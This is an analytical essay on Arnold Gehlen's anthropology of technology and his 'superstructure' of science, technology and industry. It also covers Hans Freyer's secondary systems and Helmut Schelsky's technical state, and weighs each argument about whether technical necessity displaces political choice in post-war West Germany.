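# Arnold Gehlen's "superstructure" of science, technology and industry, and the West German technocracy debate

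## Gehlen's theory of technology and its post-war setting

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) was a German philosopher and sociologist who traced technology to human biological weakness. He also held that modern science, technology and industry had grown into a single "superstructure" whose parts depend on and drive one another. In the 1960s this idea contributed to a West German dispute over whether technical necessity was replacing political choice. Hans Freyer (1887–1969) and Helmut Schelsky (1912–1984), two sociologists close to Gehlen, also shaped the dispute. Freyer described modern society as a "secondary system" built to a rational plan. In Schelsky's model of the "technical state", government decisions follow from scientific and technical requirements. The three knew one another from the University of Leipzig, and all had careers under National Socialism before they wrote the works at issue.

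### From Leipzig to the Federal Republic

Freyer was the senior figure. He came to Leipzig in 1925, founded the university's sociology department and headed it until 1948, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Sociology From the Right*. In the Weimar Republic he belonged to the "conservative revolution", a group of right-wing intellectuals who rejected liberalism and parliamentary rule and hoped for an upheaval that would restore a supposedly timeless order. From 1938 to 1944 he was a visiting professor in Budapest, where he also ran the German Scientific Institute.

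Gehlen rose fast after 1933. He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933, and within a week the Prussian ministry of science appointed him to stand in at Frankfurt for Paul Tillich, a socialist theologian whom the regime had classed as politically unreliable. The following winter he was Freyer's assistant in Leipzig. In 1934 he took over the chair of his doctoral supervisor, Hans Driesch, whom the regime had also forced out. He moved to Königsberg in 1938 and to Vienna in 1940. Klinger (1997), in *Zucht und Leistung*, reports that Gehlen also served as a party cell leader until 1935, vetted appointments at Leipzig on political grounds for two semesters, assessed new philosophy books for Alfred Rosenberg's office until 1940, and worked in army psychology from 1941. After denazification he taught at the administrative college in Speyer and, from 1962, at Aachen.

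Schelsky studied under both men and, as a student, was a committed member of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. In 1943, aged 31, he was appointed professor at the Reich University of Strasbourg. War service kept him from taking up the post, as he and his pupils later said in his defence, but Kersting, in *Helmut Schelskys „Skeptische Generation" von 1957*, points to research suggesting that he had already taught there as a stand-in. His past blocked his first attempt to obtain a chair in Hamburg but did little harm to his career after that. He had the chair by the mid-1950s and moved in 1960 to Münster, where he also directed what was then the largest social research institute in Europe. Kersting counts him among the most influential founders of post-war German sociology.

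### How conservatives made peace with industrial society

Defeat had ruled out the older conservative programmes. Conservatives had sought an alliance with National Socialism and so helped Hitler to power, and after 1945 few Germans wanted to call themselves conservative. As a result, according to Steber (2017) in *Die schwierige Suche nach dem Konservativen in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, conservatives in the Bonn Republic, unlike those in Weimar, could speak publicly only as conservatives within liberal democracy.

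In the inter-war years, Freyer had hoped that a "revolution from the right" would restore political control over technology. By the 1950s, according to Fomichev's *Технократическая структура как опция консервативного порядка и ее кризис* (2026), he no longer believed that the people could resist the power of technology, and he expected any new revolution merely to hand the administrative apparatus to a different group. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe, reviewing Freyer in 1959, called this a conservative revolution that had reconciled itself to the inevitable.

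Resignation explains why conservatives put up with industrial society, but some of them went further and approved of it. A highly technical order seems to have attracted them because it looked able to provide stability, hierarchy and discipline without a crown, a church or a mystical people to justify them. If a decision follows from a constraint inherent in the matter (*Sachzwang*), citizens have little left to argue about. The political scientist Martin Greiffenhagen gave this position its name in *Technokratischer Konservatismus* (1971). He meant the name as a reproach, because on his account conservatives now defended authority and institutions for which they could no longer offer any higher justification. In *Das Dilemma des Konservatismus in Deutschland* he judged that German conservatism, as a political force, had dissolved into liberalism by accepting the capitalist industrial system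 and its constraints without reserve.

The historian Dirk van Laak later used the term less polemically. Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, summarises his account as a contest between a renewed Christian conservatism, which tried to mobilise eternal values against modernity, and a pragmatic current, which embraced modern technology and central planning. In this account the pragmatists won and left a deeper mark on Germany after 1945 than any other kind of conservatism. Van Laak (2003), in *From the conservative revolution to technocratic conservatism*, also plays down 1945 as a turning point, arguing that the main thresholds for many developments were the 1920s and the 1960s. This periodisation fits the three Leipzig men rather well.

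Their views also suited post-war West Germany. In *Staat, Technik und Gesellschaft im Neokonservatismus*, Saage (1985), a critic from the left, attributes their influence to the trends of the "economic miracle": a broad public equated technical with social progress, growth had absolute priority, and employers and unions cooperated while incomes rose. This would explain why people believed the theory whether or not it was true. Saage thought it was false because it attributed the pressures of a capitalist economy to technology itself.

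"Technocratic conservatism" remains a loose label. Fomichev objects that Greiffenhagen grouped sociologists with political practitioners such as Armin Mohler and left Freyer out. Freyer and Gehlen also differed in temper. Freyer thought technical society necessarily dehumanises and only individuals could resist it, whereas Gehlen was readier to see modern institutions as a new form of something human beings need anyway. His reason was anthropological, since if technology belongs to human nature, a conservative cannot reasonably hope to be rid of it.

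### A creature that has to act

Gehlen (1957) made this case to general readers in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The Soul in the Technical Age"). A shorter version had appeared in 1949 as "Social-psychological problems in industrial society", which later became the book's subtitle. The expanded version came out in Rowohlt's paperback encyclopaedia, one of the most influential series of the decade, and became Gehlen's best-selling work. Morat (2009), in *Der lange Schatten der Kulturkritik*, counts 15 printings and 106,000 copies by the year of Gehlen's death. In 1980 it became the first of his works to appear in English, as *Man in the Age of Technology*, translated by Patricia Lipscomb.

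The argument starts from the premise, developed in Gehlen's main work, *Der Mensch* (1940), that the human being is a *Mängelwesen*, a deficient being. Humans lack the specialised organs and reliable instincts that fit other animals to a particular environment. Naked and poorly armed, they can survive only by acting, that is, by intelligently changing whatever natural conditions they find.

Klinger reads Gehlen's 1940 book as an anthropology of the Führer state, because it fills the gap left by the missing instincts above all with discipline and leadership, and so turns the needs of life into a need to be led. In 1957 Gehlen filled the gap with technology instead. One can accept the premise that humans lack sure instincts and need something to make up for them without accepting the politics of 1940. But the change shows that the premise alone doesn't determine whether what makes up for them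 will be a leader, an institution or a machine.

### Replacement, strengthening, relief

Gehlen sorts techniques by what they do for the body. Techniques of replacement supply a performance that human organs cannot. Weapons replace the claws and horns that humans lack, and fire used for warmth replaces a missing coat of fur. In techniques of strengthening, a device outperforms an organ that humans do have. A stone in the hand strikes harder than a bare fist, and a microscope shows detail that the eye cannot see. Techniques of relief (*Entlastung*) spare the organ its work, and in the end spare people labour altogether. A wheeled cart, for example, makes dragging loads unnecessary. An aeroplane does all three at once. It replaces the wings that humans never grew, far exceeds any organic flight, and carries passengers over enormous distances with no effort on their part.

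The basic idea of organ replacement was not new. Gehlen credits Werner Sombart, Paul Alsberg and José Ortega y Gasset with deriving technology from the deficiencies of human organs, and Thies, in *So viel Seele war nie*, traces a similar theory to Ernst Kapp in 1877. Thies also notes that apes make tools, and that *Homo sapiens* has other special abilities, such as cooperating through division of labour. These points weaken the claim that technology defines the human being, but not the more modest claim that humans cannot live without it, on which the later argument depends.

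Gehlen's own examples raise a difficulty for his theory of organ replacement. He insists that the oldest and most important inventions had no model in nature: drilling wood on wood to make fire, the bow and arrow, the flint knife, and above all the wheel, an idea so abstract that the old South American civilisations did without it. But then organ replacement can explain only what a device is good for, not why people built that device rather than another. Gehlen concedes this, writing that an engine's workings follow from physics and technical considerations, and that his principles apply to technological development as a whole.

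Gehlen sees technology as first replacing organs and then replacing the organic in general, both as material and as a source of energy. Metal replaced stone and wood, steel cable replaced leather and hemp, and aniline dyes replaced indigo and purple. Citing Freyer, he adds that chemists eventually aim to make materials with whatever properties they wish. He considers the change in energy sources a key event. While wood and tame animals supplied most energy, the slow pace of organic growth limited material culture and ultimately population. Steam and combustion engines removed that limit because they run on coal and oil laid down long ago rather than on what grows back each year. Hydroelectric and nuclear power then dispense with organic sources entirely.

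Gehlen explains the direction of this trend by arguing that inorganic matter is easier to understand than life. Following the philosopher Henri Bergson, he holds that the human intellect evolved for making things and grasps rigid, inorganic matter with astonishing accuracy, but that we know hardly more about what life is than the earliest Greek philosophers did. This explanation is the weakest part of his argument because it makes the trend sound like a law. The trend he describes up to 1957 is real, but biotechnology has since turned living cells into manufacturing equipment, such as bacteria that produce insulin using an inserted human gene.

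### The circle of action

Gehlen does not think that practical purposes fully explain why people kept developing technology once their survival was secure, and he looks for an explanation in the structure of human action. The circle of action (*Handlungskreis*) is a planned and steered movement that the agent corrects by its felt success or failure and that eventually becomes an automatic habit. Someone learning to plane a board watches and feels each stroke, adjusts the next one, and after some weeks no longer thinks about it. The action runs from the board to the eye and hand and back to the board. Speaking works the same way, because speakers hear themselves. Gehlen took from the control engineer Hermann Schmidt the idea that this loop is the universal form of meaningful human expression, and he saw the same loop in what Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called feedback.

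Habit, the last step of the circle, is itself a form of relief, because an action that runs by itself leaves the higher centres of the brain free for rarer and more demanding matters. A tool brings relief by yielding more success for less exertion. Gehlen also counts magic as a form of relief. A rain spell is a set formula meant to secure the regular course of nature, and it eases the anxiety of people who have no real means of doing so. On his account, magic was for hundreds of thousands of years the "supernatural technique" that attempted what machines later achieved.

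Gehlen argues that humans live in rhythmic, self-running processes such as heartbeat, breathing and walking, and respond to similar processes outside themselves, whether in the stars or in an engine. In his view, this explains why cars fascinate the young and why inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines. He concludes that technology has instinctive, unconscious motives beneath its rational ones, and that its development as a whole follows a logic that people have pursued consistently without consciously choosing it. He quotes the industrialist Walther Rathenau, who saw mechanisation as a blind natural process that had grown up unintentionally.

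If this were right, it would partly support the view that people cannot steer technology. But the evidence is thin. People's fascination with engines does not show that they built them out of fascination, and even if nobody planned a process as a whole, people may still be able to regulate it once they notice it.

### From the tool to the automaton

Gehlen adopts Hermann Schmidt's three-stage scheme for the long-run development of technology. With a tool, the worker still supplies both the physical force and the mental effort. A power machine, such as a steam engine, takes over the physical force, and an automaton makes the worker's mental effort dispensable too. Gehlen notices that this process, which began with the hand axe and which automation methodically completes, moves inwards. People first transfer the functions of particular organs to the outside world, then bodily force as such,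 and finally the circle of action itself, including the conscious steps of checking and correction.

Only Schmidt's stages form a historical sequence, though they are easily confused with the kinds of technique described earlier. Thies presents replacement, strengthening and relief as successive steps, but Gehlen places strengthening beside replacement from the outset.

Schmidt writes that the automaton reaches without our help the purpose "that we have set ourselves". On this description, people still set the purposes that even a fully automatic machine carries out. To conclude from the three stages that humans have lost control of technology, one needs a further premise about where the purposes come from.

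Gehlen's idea of the third stage was quite concrete. Much of his material came from an engineers' conference of March 1953, so it cannot have been in the first version of the book. He distinguishes ordinary steering, in which a machine such as a car varies its activity on commands from outside, from feedback control, in which a machine varies its performance in response to its own results. In a hot-water tank, for example, the thermometer registers the temperature and switches the heating current on or off accordingly. He thought a self-steering car that relieves the driver was well within what was technically conceivable. Electronic computers already solved differential and integral equations better and faster than people, and he quotes A. Walther, one of the conference speakers, as saying that they were proving to be a source of new mathematical knowledge.

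The same loop operates inside the body. When blood pressure rises, nerves in the wall of the aorta signal to the brain stem, the peripheral vessels widen, more blood flows off and the pressure falls, until the reverse process sets in. Gehlen argues that a control loop, a human action and the regulation of blood pressure have the same form, an "isomorphism", but consist of fundamentally different elements. He therefore rejects as hasty the conclusion that engineers had discovered the mechanical nature of life. Some processes of life, including very important ones, can be copied in lifeless apparatus, but others, such as cell division, had no technical copy, and the synthesis of life was as far off as ever.

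Gehlen was similarly careful about cybernetics, the new general study of control and communication. In his 1957 text he valued the exchange of questions and theories that it allowed between engineering, physiology, psychology and perhaps sociology, but thought it was probably too early to speak of an independent science of a higher order. Thies describes him as more enthusiastic, seeing cybernetics as the super-science of the future.

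## Science, technology and industry as one superstructure

In Gehlen's history of technology, the superstructure (*Superstruktur*) emerges with modern industry. Gehlen writes in 1957 that industry, technology and natural science now presuppose one another, so understanding one requires looking at how it works with the others. They also stimulated one another historically. Modern technology advanced in the closest connection with natural science and the capitalist mode of production, which both spread at a similar speed.

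Gehlen gave a fuller definition in a 1965 essay, "Anthropologische Ansicht der Technik" ("An Anthropological View of Technology"). Koolwaay, in *Mensch und Roboter*, quotes the main passage, in which technology has a complicated relation of mutual influence with both the natural sciences and industrial machine production. Gehlen now also includes "the entire information sector", and he thinks this superstructure is what chiefly sets our culture apart from every earlier one. Earlier societies had tools, workshops and learned men, but on this view they lacked a systematic, planned interaction between technology and science. Koolwaay reads him as saying that the superstructure began to form with the industrial revolution.

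### A whole without a foundation

English translators also use "superstructure" for a different concept, Karl Marx's *Überbau*. In 1859 Marx described the economic structure of society as its real foundation, on which a legal and political superstructure rises. Industry and machinery belong to that foundation. Gehlen puts them in his *Superstruktur*, together with science, and his scheme has no equivalent of the foundation. Gehlen's three parts influence one another, but this alone does not separate him from the Marxists, since Friedrich Engels conceded late in life that law and politics react on the economy. The difference is that Engels insisted the economy decides in the end, while Gehlen denies that any one of his three parts does.

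He also rejects as outdated the idea that technology is "applied natural science". On that view, scientists discover something, engineers apply it and manufacturers produce it, with influence running in only one direction. Gehlen argues instead that the experiment links science and technology in both directions. An experimenter isolates a natural process from its surroundings, holds some conditions constant and varies others. Koolwaay explains that a machine is built in much the same way, so a process isolated in the laboratory is already close to being a technical device.

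### The cyclotron and the drug firm

Gehlen illustrates this with physics. A physicist with a new problem often needs an apparatus that does not exist yet. The problem helps define what the apparatus must do, so the physicist has to come to an understanding with the engineers. The cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles along a spiral path, already reached energies of many millions of electron volts. Its measurements go into calculations and through them into the theory. Gehlen adds that theoretical physics goes on in electronic calculating machines no less than in physicists' heads. In the 1965 essay he calls such laboratory devices machines that produce phenomena instead of goods.

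The claim that the apparatus enters the theory has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one is that physicists could not have obtained certain evidence without the cyclotron, which is plainly true. Nothing in the example supports the stronger reading, that other machines would have led to a different physics. The weaker reading is enough to show that science and technology depend on each other, but it does not cover industry, which Gehlen connects to them through organisation and money. Large companies run their own research institutes, so universities no longer have a monopoly on natural science, and industrial subsidies keep some poorly funded institutes at the technical universities going. He later named the production engineer as the profession that links technology and production.

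His other example is the making of medicines. He asks whether the foundation is the biological and chemical research, the industrial firm that uses it, or the firm's technical organisation for production and sales, and answers that the question cannot be meaningfully asked. He does not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Without research the firm has no new drug to make, without the firm a chemist may be unable to produce a compound in quantity, and without sales there is no money for further research.

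This seems right if a "foundation" means a part that could function without the others. But people also ask about foundations to find out who pays, who decides, or where a new law would have the most effect, and those questions have answers. In Gehlen's example, all three parts belong to one company, whose managers can close a laboratory or drop a product, so it is an odd choice for showing that nobody is in charge.

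### From dependence to self-propulsion

Gehlen's readers usually understand the superstructure as more than a web of dependence. Thies describes a global structure that has become independent of local conditions and individual intentions. On his reading of Gehlen, this results in a kind of technocracy in which everything must submit to factual constraints and only experts still see how things work. The concept does not require that conclusion. Hausmanninger, in *Technik, Akzeptanz, Sozialverträglichkeit*, also describes technology, economy and science as growing together into a superstructure that spreads around the world and transforms cultures, but he discusses democratic debate about technology against this background.

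The mutual dependence of science, technology and industry implies technocracy only if the system they form also drives itself, and if nobody willed its course or can redirect it. Gehlen tends not to separate these claims, but each needs its own argument.

Mutual dependence alone does not keep science, technology and industry advancing, because parts that need one another can also hold one another up. If physicists cannot go on without a new accelerator, whoever funds it can stop them by refusing to pay. The United States Congress did so in 1993, when it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after about two billion dollars had been spent on it. The physicists' problem had defined the apparatus, as Gehlen describes, but it was never completed. For the superstructure to drive itself, each advance must also make the next one cheaper,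 easier or harder to refuse.

Capitalism is probably the best explanation available to Gehlen for how the superstructure propels itself. In 1957 he wrote that the "machine culture" arose in places that had analytic natural science, the first power machines and the spirit of rational capitalism, which developed these beginnings further. Competing firms have to adopt what their rivals have adopted, and they spend part of their profit on more research. But this mechanism depends on property law, patents and rules of competition, all of which legislatures can change. The 1965 definition mentions only "industrial machine production", and leaving out capitalism makes the pressure seem to come from the machines. Saage's complaint that Gehlen and his allies blamed technology for the constraints of a capitalist economy has some force here.

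### From self-propulsion to loss of control

Even if the superstructure does drive itself, people might still be able to steer it. In Gehlen's own example of feedback, a hot-water tank keeps its temperature because the heater and thermometer depend on each other. So mutual dependence does not imply lack of control. It may even give a regulator more places to intervene, because a change in one part will reach the others.

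West Germany soon had a case of this in the pharmaceutical industry, the one Gehlen had picked. In October 1957 the firm Chemie Grünenthal began to sell the sedative thalidomide under the name Contergan. It withdrew the drug in 1961, after thousands of children had been born with severe malformations. A 1976 law required firms to show that a new medicine was safe and effective before they could sell it, so they had to change their research.

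Gehlen's better argument is that nobody can plan the superstructure because nobody can survey it. In a passage from the 1965 essay that Koolwaay quotes, he says that rational behaviour no longer means controlling how things hang together, but reacting as well as possible to unexpected data that keep arriving in streams of events too large for anyone to survey. This is a good reason to distrust central planning, but it does not rule out regulation. Regulators can correct a process they do not fully understand, just as a thermostat can control a room's temperature without any information about what is changing it. They need the power to act, and they need to notice bad results in time, which in the case of Contergan they did only very late.

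Gehlen also says that humanity now depends on technology and industrial production for its existence, and Thies reports that he viewed the superstructure positively for this reason. This dependence rules out getting rid of the superstructure as a whole, but not choosing between one drug, reactor or weapon and another. Gehlen seems to leave that choice open, because he regards technology as morally neutral. He writes that even the crudest hand axe had the same ambiguity as atomic energy, since it was both a useful tool and a deadly weapon.

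The philosopher Günther Anders, whose *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man") appeared in 1956, disagreed. He pointed to technologies such as the hydrogen bomb that nobody can use for a noble purpose. Thies adds that each device lends itself to some uses and excludes others. If this is right, people have less freedom than Gehlen's remark about the hand axe implies. But that loss of freedom would come from the design of particular devices, which people can study and sometimes prohibit, and would have little to do with how science, technology and industry depend on one another.

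### A law behind people's backs

Gehlen bases his argument that nobody willed the development of technology on a law, not on the superstructure. In the 1965 essay he derived this law from Schmidt's three stages, which run from the tool to the automaton. According to the law, a process within technology that humanity as a whole never willed works behind people's backs, or instinctively, through the whole history of culture. The process ends in the fullest possible automation, because people then have no field of human performance left to transfer to machines.

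But hardly anything important in history has happened because humanity as a whole willed it. Nobody designed the German language or the price of wheat, yet governments have reformed spelling and supported farm prices.

Gehlen's appeal to unconscious drives would explain why nobody can change a process that nobody willed. He quotes Schmidt's claim that any group of people would, under the same conditions, instinctively transfer work to tools and machines again. If so, a society could interrupt the process only for a time. Gehlen names two drives. One is the striving for power over nature, which he considers a correct but insufficient explanation. He thinks human beings also try, with the same blind energy, to objectify themselves, that is, to find or build images of their own nature in the outside world.

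As evidence, Gehlen mentions that engineers developed feedback controllers without knowing that living bodies regulate themselves in the same way. People noticed the similarity only afterwards, and he infers that the engineers had modelled life processes "unconsciously and instinctively". A simpler explanation is that anything that must hold a quantity steady against unpredictable disturbances, whether an artery or a boiler, has to respond to deviations from the desired level, so natural selection and engineering can both arrive at feedback because it works.

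A universal drive also cannot explain why the superstructure arose only once, in Western Europe and America. Gehlen attributes its origin to the meeting of science, machines and capitalism there, and uses the drives mainly to explain why machine culture then spread so fast around the world. He says that rational motives alone cannot explain this spread, but colonial conquest, trade and the fear of better-armed neighbours seem sufficient. The argument is also in tension with his anthropology. In *Der Mensch*, humans have to act because they lack reliable instincts, so it is strange that they should follow an instinct-like logic for half a million years without noticing.

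Even if the drives exist, they give little support to the superstructure thesis. A law that has operated since the first hand axes can't depend on the union of science, technology and industry, which is about two centuries old. At most, the union sped up an old process. Gehlen therefore has two separate arguments for the loss of control, one from interdependence and one from human nature, and neither makes up for the other's weakness.

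### Means in search of purposes

A third, more interesting argument leads to the same conclusion. Schmidt had assumed that people set purposes and automatons carry them out, but Gehlen doubts that modern people still work in that order. In a passage that Koolwaay quotes, he observes that they increasingly vary the means and procedures, try out every possibility and see what emerges, rather than look for the best means to a purpose they can already define. If purposes appear only after the methods, people do not steer technology by setting goals for it.

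He calls this the experimental way of thinking and regards it as the main thing that science and technology have passed on to the rest of culture. People who think this way are indifferent to content and care only about how one can bring about anything at all. Gehlen finds it wherever people replace an accepted axiom with a new one to see what follows, or take a method from its original setting and try it elsewhere. This attitude developed first in science and technology, whose enormous success established it in society, and he writes that it now spreads as irresistibly as doom.

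Gehlen took his examples from painting, architecture and sociology. To him, Picasso's endless series of pictures looked like procedures that the painter ran through out of interest in the result, rather than attempts to reach a goal. Architects reversed the axioms that a house stands on a foundation and has four corners, and built with hanging membranes, cable nets and the principle of the soap bubble. In sociology, Vilfredo Pareto stopped asking whether philosophies, dogmas and ideologies were true. He treated them as actions in the making, compared large numbers of them, separated what varied from what stayed the same, and inferred constant instincts from what stayed the same. Gehlen admired the method but noticed that nobody could say any longer what Pareto was talking about outside Pareto's own definitions. Gehlen thought that art and science, at their most advanced points, had become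 accessible only to virtuosos.

Some of this is resemblance. A chemist's experiment can fail because nature does not behave as expected, and Picasso faced no comparable test. Gehlen is careful to say that he claims no direct causal link between technology and modern art, only that technology, the more powerful of the two, went first and opened the way.

The point about purposes survives this objection because it describes much industrial research well, but it only moves human choice to a later stage. Chemists may test thousands of compounds with no particular disease in mind, but someone then decides which results to pursue, finance and sell. In Koolwaay's own subject, building robots that deal with people, this can be the person who brings the different fields together. He calls this person a "combinator" and thinks Gehlen had still reserved the role for the production engineer. Someone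 also chose the setting and tasks of one such project, and could have chosen others. Sociologists from Duisburg helped translate the work of carers in a nursing home into tasks for two robots, one for transport and monitoring and the other for serving drinks and keeping residents active.

### Cultural crystallisation

Gehlen had already compared the history of modern painting to a chemist's series of experiments, in which nobody returns to what is exhausted. In "Über kulturelle Kristallisation" ("On Cultural Crystallisation", 1961), he extended this idea to culture as a whole. He took the word "crystallisation" from Pareto and used it for the state a cultural field reaches when people have developed all its basic possibilities, including the counter-positions. Work in the field continues and surprises still occur, but only within a framework that no longer changes. Gehlen thought that this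 had happened to the great political ideologies as well as to art and philosophy. He predicted that the history of ideas was over and that humanity had arrived in *posthistoire*, the condition after history, though scientific and technical progress would continue.

This closely resembles the law of technology. Full automation is also a last stage, after which people can improve their devices indefinitely without reaching a new stage. In both cases Gehlen infers from a list of known possibilities that no others exist. It is hard to see how anyone inside the process could know this. He also needs to explain why experimenting should exhaust art and politics but not physics. Presumably he would say that physicists keep finding new material in nature, whereas people can only recombine what ideologies already contain.

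Politics changed more than Gehlen expected. In 1983 the Greens entered the West German parliament with a programme that attacked economic growth and nuclear power, both of which all the established parties had supported. A defender of Gehlen might reply that the Greens merely revived an old romantic distrust of industry. They may have, but if every new movement counts as a variation on an old one, no event could refute the claim that the alternatives are exhausted.

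### Inside the apparatus

Still, Gehlen did not advise people to withdraw from industrial society. He had no patience with cultural pessimism, and Thies sums up his position as "back to culture", against Rousseau's "back to nature". At the end of the 1957 book, Gehlen writes that people can rescue culture only by bringing it inside the apparatus, not by preserving it alongside. By culture he means, among other things, a certain distance from mere facts, a sense for what is vulnerable or unspoken in a situation, and a readiness to let other people outgrow themselves by assuming that they can.

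He expects readers to find such ideals anaemic and takes the objection seriously. Following the philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, he holds that the higher levels of reality are free in relation to the lower ones, but that the lower ones are stronger. Good taste and a sense of justice therefore usually lose against massive interests. Only institutions can sometimes appear almost to reverse this relation, because in them people serve ideals by pursuing their interests. In law, for example, anyone who pursues an advantage methodically over a long time has to take the trust of others into account, and so has to make concessions to justice. Justice is not guaranteed, since people can also practise law as a mindless habit or, for a short while, as fraud, but it remains possible as long as the institution exists.

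Individuals matter for the same reason. Gehlen looks for truly admirable personalities less among writers and artists than among people who make the demanding aims of the mind count within the apparatus. Such people act from more motives than the situation requires or others expect. Gehlen ends the book by calling a personality "an institution in a single case".

This leaves more to human agency than the law of 1965 allows. Gehlen may have meant only that decent officials and engineers can civilise a process they cannot direct. Crystallisation would fit that reading, because it leaves people to maintain institutions whose basic forms are already settled. But he also recalls that the ancients built temples to their lawgivers and the founders of their institutions. If law can bind a merchant's self-interest to justice, it can bind a drug company's research to the safety of patients. A legislature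 that does this has changed the course of one part of the superstructure.

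## Secondary systems and the technical state

A legislature can change the course of the superstructure only while it still has decisions to make, and in 1961 Helmut Schelsky argued that it would soon have hardly any. In 1955 his teacher Hans Freyer had described the kind of society in which this might happen, though Freyer expected a rather different outcome.

### Freyer's secondary systems

Freyer developed the concept of the secondary system in *Theorie des gegenwärtigen Zeitalters* ("Theory of the Present Age", 1955). A secondary system is a social order that people construct from its own premises, without relying on existing customs and ties. Its designers decide in advance which functions it needs, and people take part only by performing those functions. A village, by contrast, developed without a designer, and people belonged to it as whole persons, along with their families, reputations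 and old quarrels.

Road traffic is a simple example. Traffic planners treat people only as drivers, passengers and pedestrians, so a widow and a bishop both have to stop at a red light. The same widow is a staff number at the factory and a policyholder at the insurance office, and she can give up one of these roles without affecting the others. An obvious advantage is that a stranger can drive through Hamburg on the first day, whereas belonging to a village may take twenty years.

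Freyer saw these systems as a layer on top of older ways of life. The political sociologist Stammer (1961), in *Gesellschaftliche Entwicklungsperspektiven und pluralitäre Demokratie*, quotes his description of them as an "unconnected sediment" over earlier history. Freyer used a similar image, without the term "secondary system", in *La Sociedad Industrial como Objeto Específico de la Sociología*, an article for a Mexican journal. Industrial society, he wrote, spreads over traditional orders much as modern states cover the natural soil with asphalt. In the nineteenth century the first industrial districts were still islands in a largely unchanged countryside, and factory owners kept habits from the craft workshop and the patriarchal household. In the twentieth century the industrial system became independent of these foundations. People anywhere can learn its technology, because it is scientific,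 and copy its institutions, because they are rational. A community that has lived in the same way for thousands of years can therefore become an industrial society within one lifetime. According to Hungarian Conservative, Freyer feared that this would destroy each culture's particular character, and so threaten nations.

Freyer set what he called the "holding powers" (*haltende Mächte*), inherited forces such as family, faith and attachment to a homeland, against the secondary systems. On this view, planned systems use human qualities they cannot produce. A hospital administrator can schedule a nurse for six in the morning, but the nurse must have learned elsewhere to be kind to patients. In his article, Freyer was fairly hopeful about this inheritance. He thought that many traditions fail when a people industrialises, but that industrialisation also revives inherited forces. He even wanted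 sociologists to study the "healthy obstacles" to industrialisation.

In the same article, however, Freyer observes that families, neighbours, churches and charities used to protect people in need, and that a bureaucratic welfare state now does much of this work. If so, the secondary systems take over the everyday tasks that kept the inherited forces alive. A family can survive without these tasks, and may even be happier, but Freyer needed to show that it would still be strong enough to restrain the secondary systems. This difficulty may help explain why he came to expect resistance only from individuals.

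Freyer also believed that secondary systems tend towards totalitarian rule. Stammer told a trade union conference in July 1961 that this view was highly contestable. He gave no argument, but his account of West Germany suggests one. Firms, parties and unions are all rationally constructed organisations with a hierarchy and expert staff, yet they compete with one another, and citizens who belong to none of them risk losing touch with politics altogether. On this account, such organisations can protect people against a planned society, as long as no single one absorbs the rest. Freyer himself distinguished a western form of industrial society, which integrates interests through pluralism, from a totalitarian communist one, so totalitarianism is a danger of industrial society rather than its natural outcome.

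### Schelsky's lecture

Schelsky gave his lecture "Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation" ("Man in Scientific Civilisation") on 15 March 1961, to a research association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. He spoke mainly about the position of human beings in the industrial world and discussed the state only as an illustration. But in May the journal *atomzeitalter* printed extracts under the title "Democratic State and Modern Technology". Schäfers (2009), in *Helmut Schelsky*, a memoir by a former student, recalls the long debates that followed in the journal and elsewhere.

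Schelsky's first premise is that people now live in a world they have made. Haring, in *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs*, reconstructs the argument from the 1965 reprint. Schelsky starts from Gehlen's idea that humans are deficient beings, but he regards modern technology as a way of thinking as well as a set of tools. Engineers break down an object or an action into elements that do not occur in that form in nature, then recombine them for the greatest possible effect. Psychologists and organisation experts treat human beings in the same way. Every technical success creates social and psychological problems, which in Schelsky's view people can solve only by further technical means, which create new problems. He calls this circle the inner law of scientific civilisation. Since nobody can foresee the next problem, people can only react, and long-term planning becomes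 impossible.

As Haring points out, Schelsky insisted that technology is a human product. In his account, people submit to requirements they themselves created, so it would be wrong to summarise it as the rule of machines over people.

The next premise is that each technical problem has one best solution. Schelsky called this, in English, "the best one way", which recalls the "one best way" of Frederick Taylor's scientific management. On this view, science has not found the best solution in every case, but it comes closer as it advances, which leaves politicians less room to decide for themselves.

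Schelsky then argues that the state merges with modern technology. He redefines the sovereign as whoever controls the most effective scientific and technical means used in a society. This looks like an answer to the jurist Carl Schmitt, who in 1922 had defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Schelsky presumably reasons that a state with second-rate weapons or power stations would not stay sovereign for long. So the state has to adopt the most effective means, and in doing so it also adopts effectiveness as its standard.

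If all this is true, the rule of persons over persons ends. Officials operate an apparatus that has to be run correctly instead of imposing their will on citizens, and a statesman becomes an analyst, designer and planner. This kind of government has all the authority it requires as long as the apparatus works, so it does not need to justify itself.

Finally, Schelsky argues that democracy loses its "classical substance". On page 453 of the reprint, he writes that the inherent requirements of the matter replace the political will of the people. He did not expect anyone to abolish elections or parliament, but he called the old forms of rule empty shells. The government would administer what is technically necessary, parliament would check that it did so competently, and the people would be the object of the state's techniques. Political persuasion would survive as a way to get citizens to accept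 measures the experts already knew to be right.

The argument depends almost entirely on there being one best solution. If engineers can offer a minister two workable solutions, someone has to choose between them, and whoever chooses still rules in that matter. A state that merges with technology would then have more to decide than before, because it would have more means available.

### Requirements, constraints and models

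Most readers have discussed the lecture under the heading of *Sachzwang*, or factual constraint, but in the passages on which the argument rests (pp. 449 and 453), Schelsky writes *Sachgesetzlichkeit*, a lawfulness or requirement inherent in the matter. The words are close in meaning, but *Sachgesetzlichkeit* suggests how engineers must build a bridge if it is to carry lorries, while *Sachzwang* suggests that they have to build the bridge. Schelsky's argument depends on the second idea, but examples from engineering support only the first.

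Schelsky used the term *Sachzwang* (factual constraint) himself a few years later. *Über die Abstraktheiten des »technischen« Planungsbegriffs in den Sozialwissenschaften* (Schelsky 1967) examines what happens when social planners think like builders, who have the finished house in mind before they start. Factual constraint, he wrote, is then really the constraint of the plan. The planners' goals force certain means on them, but the goals themselves may be pure fantasy. This notion of constraint is sensible, but the constraint no longer applies to anyone who drops the goal.

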